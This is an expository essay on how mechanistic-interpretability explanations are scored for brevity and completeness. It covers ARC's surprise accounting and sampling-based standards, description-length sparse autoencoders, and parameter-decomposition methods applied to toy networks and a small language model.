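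The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and has to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Its weights divide the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants that depend on the region. In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the appropriate constant is larger. The right answer changes at the line x₀ = x₁, which runs through the other two regions, so the constants there have to be almost equal.

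| Step in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons to put the network in a standard form | 0 |
| Check the signs of 10 parameters, and whether each of four is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the form of the six regions | 0 |
| Check which constant is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that the constants agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

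The explanation predicts an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, because training probably had to make the constants nearly equal. It therefore considers the network fully understood. ARC also used the analysis to write down weights for a same-sized network that is always right.

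Checking regions one by one is close to brute force, and ARC wouldn't accept it for a much deeper network, even if every check succeeded. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the surprise could exceed the number of bits in the weights, which limits how much optimisation they can contain.

The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

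The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Several others compute the maximum with one number left out. The researchers extended this idea to design a network that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. They therefore hadn't established that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

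Two readers then published partial analyses. One closely approximated the activity of four neurons but hadn't examined ten others. The other, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons" and found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy. Nearly the whole network is necessary, so searching for a minimal circuit would help little. Neither reader calculated the network's accuracy from its weights, which ARC requires of an explanation.

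### Which steps are free

The total of 40 bits depends on ARC's decision to assign zero bits to two of the steps. ARC does this for any step that doesn't depend on the network's parameters. This is reasonable, since a fact that holds for all weights can't be a coincidence of these particular weights. But it means an extremely long derivation can add zero bits, whereas a measure of proof length would count every operation.

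The total surprise also depends on which alternatives we consider possible. In the circuit example, ARC assumed that both trees have the same shape and use the inputs in the same order. If we thought the second tree could have used the eight inputs in any order, the matching orders would add log₂(8!) ≈ 15 bits of surprise, raising the best explanation's total from 23 bits to 38. That would still be much lower than the totals for the other explanations. But the extra 15 bits could make a complete explanation look incomplete when we compare its total with the bits of optimisation, unless we count the optimisation using the same set of alternatives.

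The amount of optimisation that went into a trained network is uncertain. ARC didn't measure it for the 10-parameter network and judged only that 40 bits was plausible. Surprise accounting is therefore better for ranking explanations of one network than for showing that an explanation is complete.

### Competing with sampling

ARC now relies more on a second standard that avoids some of these problems. It measures how accurately an explanation lets us estimate a network's average performance for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random inputs would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate based on an explanation should be at least as accurate with the same computation.

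ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given a suitable explanation. To exclude disguised sampling, ARC requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure and not by generalising from examples. Suppose a network has 20 true-or-false inputs, and the explanation gives us reason to expect an average output of 0. If we try 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate should count only those 100 outputs as 1, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until there is a structural reason to expect the other outputs to be 1 too. A partial lookup table thus gets credit only for the rows it contains. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so this standard is also partly informal.

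The first version of the conjecture also had a loophole, because the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could repeat it. ARC closed it by splitting the input into two parts and requiring accurate averages over one part for random values of the other. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's parameters, so it generally has no room to list the average for every value.

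That limit on length is looser than those in the circuit searches. ARC expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because it is meant for an algorithm to use. An explanation is nontrivial if it makes better estimates possible, and it need not give anyone insight. This is a serious drawback for researchers who want to understand a network themselves, but less so for predicting rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples, while someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸ samples. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to collect such structure during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and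 then train the model to reduce that estimate.

ARC's main results so far concern networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match any other method if they can use the network's training history. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), Hilton, Robinson and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to match sampling on several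 other problems with random parameters.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so these estimates need no explanation of the particular network. In a trained network, some of the correlations the method ignores can become important, and the estimator would need an explanation that identifies them. The results therefore don't meet ARC's challenge in *AlgZoo*, which is to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes that also uses random networks.

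ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, and found several problems where one does. But *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample. The weaker conjecture, that a mechanistic estimate can always at least match sampling, remains open.

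Even if good explanations always exist, finding them could be too hard. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that they exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

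## Description length as a training objective

Surprise accounting and compact proofs score explanations that someone has already found. Researchers can also make brevity part of the search itself.

A flexible enough probe can learn to predict almost any property from a network's activations, so high accuracy may reveal little about the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, only the difference of two percentage points is evidence about the network.

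In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, retrains the probe after each block and uses its predictions to encode the next. Labels that the probe confidently predicts take few bits. A probe that has to memorise each word uses many bits before it becomes accurate, so its total is high even if its final accuracy is good.

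### Counting bits for a sparse autoencoder

Limiting the number of active features doesn't stop a sparse autoencoder's dictionary from becoming a lookup table with one feature per activation vector. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity. They imagine sending activations to a friend who needs to reconstruct them to within some tolerance. For each activation vector, the message takes about

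L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for the strength of each, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. Identifying one of D features takes log₂ D bits.

The receiver also needs the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their calculation because the sender transmits it only once, so its share of the total description length shrinks as the dataset grows. But a dictionary with one feature per activation vector grows with the dataset, so its share doesn't shrink. Suppose we send a million vectors from GPT-2, each with 768 numbers, and use 7 bits per number.

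| What we send | Active features | Bits per vector for features | Bits per vector for the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | None | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| A dictionary of 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 | 134 | 1,539 |
| One feature per vector | 1 | 27 | 5,376 | 5,403 |

The last row is as sparse as possible, and it would need the fewest bits if we ignored the dictionary. When we count the dictionary, it needs slightly more bits than sending the raw activations. The comparison slightly favors the middle row, because that dictionary explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

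Ayonrinde and colleagues penalise the lookup table differently, by giving it a feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that just identifying a feature takes 1,999 bits. They report a total of 13,993 bits, but they got this by multiplying the 1,999 bits by the 7 bits for strength. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary dictionary's 1,405 bits, but by a much smaller margin.

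The dictionary of 25,000 features already existed, so its size wasn't a result of the method. To select a size, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and chose the one with the shortest description. Its dictionary was of intermediate size, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Autoencoders with smaller dictionaries used many features at once, most of them small fragments of digits. Those with larger dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, which made them close to lookup tables.

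Description length can also discourage a dictionary from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version is always sparser, because at most one feature is active at a time.

| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average active features | Bits per input |
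|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Three features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs | Three features | 0.12 | 0.69 |

A sparsity penalty is lower with three features in both cases, but a separate feature for "A and B" shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough.

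### How the code affects the result

These totals depend on how the sender encodes the message. The figures in the last table assume that the sender encodes each feature separately, which can make an efficient dictionary look wasteful. Suppose a dictionary has features for "animal" and "bird", and the sender specifies whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is active. The message is then shorter than with separate features for birds and other animals, although more features are active on average.

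If the tolerance is loose enough, the average activation is an acceptable reconstruction of every vector, and the shortest description has no features. In the online version of *Interpretability as Compression*, the researchers acknowledge that they can't always rule out trivial solutions, because the result depends on the tolerance and the dataset. When a reader asked in the comments whether one autoencoder might be better at low precision and another at high precision, the researchers replied that they expected this could happen but hadn't tested it rigorously.

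The later paper *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) explicitly includes the dictionary in the description length, along with the bits needed to encode which groups of features are active, their strengths and the remaining error. For the image model DINOv3, dictionaries with grouped features needed fewer bits than ordinary sparse autoencoders at every size tested, and groups of two to four dimensions usually worked best.

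Ayonrinde and colleagues had to train many autoencoders before choosing one. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead penalizes dictionary size in the training objective. The objective has the usual penalties on error and total activity, plus a penalty for each feature equal to its greatest strength on any input. If every feature's greatest strength is 1, a lookup table with one feature for each of 1,000 inputs has a penalty of 1,000, while a dictionary of 50 shared features has a penalty of 50. This rewards reusing features, though the penalty only approximates a count of bits.

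### Splitting the weights into components

Activations are the results of a computation, so a short description of them may not explain how the network produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) therefore decomposes the weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, P₂, … that sum to θ. Each component can include weights from any layer.

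1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up the k components with the largest contributions, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three penalties.

- Faithfulness penalises the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
- Minimality penalises the difference between the output of the k selected components and the output of the full network.
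- Simplicity penalises Σ|λ|ᵖ for the selected components, where λ stands for the singular values of their weight matrices and p is between 0 and 1. This approximates a penalty on rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from and writes to.

(In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs.)

One of Braun and colleagues' test networks shows why all three penalties are needed. It compresses 40 input features into 10 numbers and reconstructs the features as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W stores one feature, and few features are active at once. Suppose only one feature is active and k is 1.

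| Components | Add up to W | One component reproduces the output | Rank of that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of W | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Each of the 400 weights separately | Yes | No | 1 |
| Each column of a rotated copy of W | No | Yes | 1 |
| Each column of W | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The first row is the whole-model explanation, which only the simplicity penalty excludes. In the second row, every component is simple, but the network needs ten of them to process one feature, so minimality excludes it. The third row describes weights that produce the same behaviour but differ from the network's, so faithfulness excludes it. Rotating the ten numbers changes W but leaves WᵀW unchanged. Only the last row does well on all three penalties.

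The method came close to that answer. The learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones, where 1 means the directions match exactly, but were about 6% too short. In a smaller version with five features and two hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.998 and the columns were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues found training on the smaller version very brittle.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributes to several functions. The method found a component for each function. As long as the components for the active inputs stayed on, switching off half the components usually changed the output only slightly, but some components also included part of a second function. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the method still found components that spanned both layers,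 but more of them mixed two functions.

All these networks are tiny. Each component in a decomposition of this kind takes as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses.

### Random partial ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to choose k. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory and make a separate simplicity penalty unnecessary. Small auxiliary networks then predict the importance g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).

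The researchers test these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance, g, and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.4 can end up at any strength from 40% to 100%, and one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from 0% to 100%. The output should match the original network's for any choice of these random numbers.

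If this were the only requirement, the auxiliary networks could set every importance to 1. No subcomponent would lose strength, so the output would match perfectly. This is the whole-model explanation again, so training also penalises the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents.

Random masks also treat cancelling pairs differently from an ordinary ablation. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both is harmless, but random masks usually weaken them by different amounts, which changes the output and makes both count as important. If they are in the same matrix, training can instead remove this padding by shrinking both to zero, which leaves their sum unchanged.

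In the networks that compress features, the new method recovered the directions almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the true ones. It also worked on a version with an extra layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged, a network on which attribution-based decomposition had failed. The method used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for that layer, the smallest number that can add up to the layer.

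The new results also contradicted an earlier one for the network with 50 neurons. Attribution-based decomposition had split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. With stochastic decomposition, the matrix turned out to work as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier answer was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

Their own method still depends on the weight they give the importance penalty. When the weight was too low, one input feature activated many subcomponents. When it was too high, the method split the output matrix into too many pieces and reproduced the network's output poorly. They could recognise the right weight because they already knew how the toy networks worked, but nobody has that knowledge of a language model.

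### Decomposing a language model

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, though it can only weaken subcomponents that the method labels unimportant. This resembles the adversary proposed for causal scrubbing. Random and adversarial masks both guard against a kind of lookup table that would pass if the test always removed every unimportant subcomponent.

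That lookup table has one component for each input in the dataset, a made-up set of weights marked as important only on that input. One more component, never marked as important, makes all the components add up to the real weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and the dataset has three inputs. Three components of 2 and a leftover component of −4 add up to 2. The output on each input is right with only that input's component on, but the decomposition contains three mechanisms where the network has one.

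We can detect this trick by requiring the output to stay the same whichever unimportant components are turned on, fully or partly. If we turn on half of a second component, the weight becomes 3 and the output is wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of many. If one input needs components A and B and another needs B and C, the network should handle both correctly with A, B and C on.

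A rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs, so the researchers also penalise subcomponents that are important on many tokens. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens is n log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent with two jobs, each on a different 500 tokens, has a penalty of about 9,970, while two separate subcomponents have a combined penalty of about 8,970. Without this term, the training loss would not favour separating the jobs.

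Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token. The table gives the decomposition's loss (its error at predicting text) and the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss.

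| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training completed by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The short description therefore loses much of what the model learned late in training. It still compares well with the only similar figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features raised the loss to the level GPT-4 had reached after about 10% of its training, though percentages for such different models are hard to compare.

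The decomposition also showed little splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they tested for comparison, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

Some subcomponents had clear roles. One pair, spread across several attention heads, made the model attend to recent tokens, and ablating one member sharply reduced that attention. Another subcomponent was important when the model completed emoticons. The researchers edited it to make the model complete them with "o", but the edit had some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

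The main weakness is that a more persistent adversary can still break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adjusting the masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. But complete robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many unused parts until they change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, which is sensible but makes the standard a matter of judgement.

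The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready to use at scale on models people care about, which is optimistic given that the results come from one small model.

### Which methods reward simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability methods by which qualities of a good explanation each method rewards. They draw these qualities from the philosophy of science and distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that can generate it.

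| Method | How it treats simplicity |
|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | The researcher chooses the number of clusters |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | Training limits the number of active features |
| Autoencoders chosen by description length | The researcher counts bits |
| Circuits | Completeness and minimality encourage it, but can conflict with faithfulness |
| Compact proofs | A shorter computation counts directly in an explanation's favour |

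They consider compact proofs especially promising, and credit description length with reducing unwanted feature splitting and giving a principled way to choose a dictionary's size. Ayonrinde helped develop the description-length method, so their assessment of it isn't independent.

Simplicity alone isn't enough for them. They also want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small changes make them worse. Formally, an explanation E should be at a local maximum of

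log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, maximising this is the same as minimising a two-part description length. A padded circuit fails, because removing an idle component lowers k without affecting accuracy. But the test only considers small changes, so like local minimality it can miss a much better explanation that would take many changes to reach.

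By this standard, sparse autoencoders have a weakness that counting bits doesn't fully fix. Some features help reconstruct the activations but barely affect the network's output, so a researcher could change them with little consequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticise circuit research for treating each circuit separately. If two tasks use the same attention head, researchers usually get no credit for an explanation that covers both. They do get some credit with a shared dictionary, because the sender transmits each feature only once.

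### Short descriptions that people can't read

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that an explanation has to compress in a way that helps someone understand. It gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey require features to be independently additive, meaning that we can interpret each one separately and combine the interpretations. A more complicated decoder might need fewer bits, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to check. The requirement excludes such decoders by design, because minimizing the bit count alone might not.

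Parameter decomposition similarly measures something different from what people want to understand. It shortens the list of weights a network uses on each input, but the length of that list doesn't reflect whether two weights interact in simple or complicated ways once their outputs reach a neuron. The penalties also leave out the size of the auxiliary network that predicts which subcomponents matter. For the language model, this predictor is itself a transformer that reads the model's activations, and anyone who wants to know why a subcomponent matters on one input and not another would have to understand the predictor too.

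Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They traced how subcomponents influence one another on particular prompts, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the resulting graphs without running the model. They also say there is still no principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.
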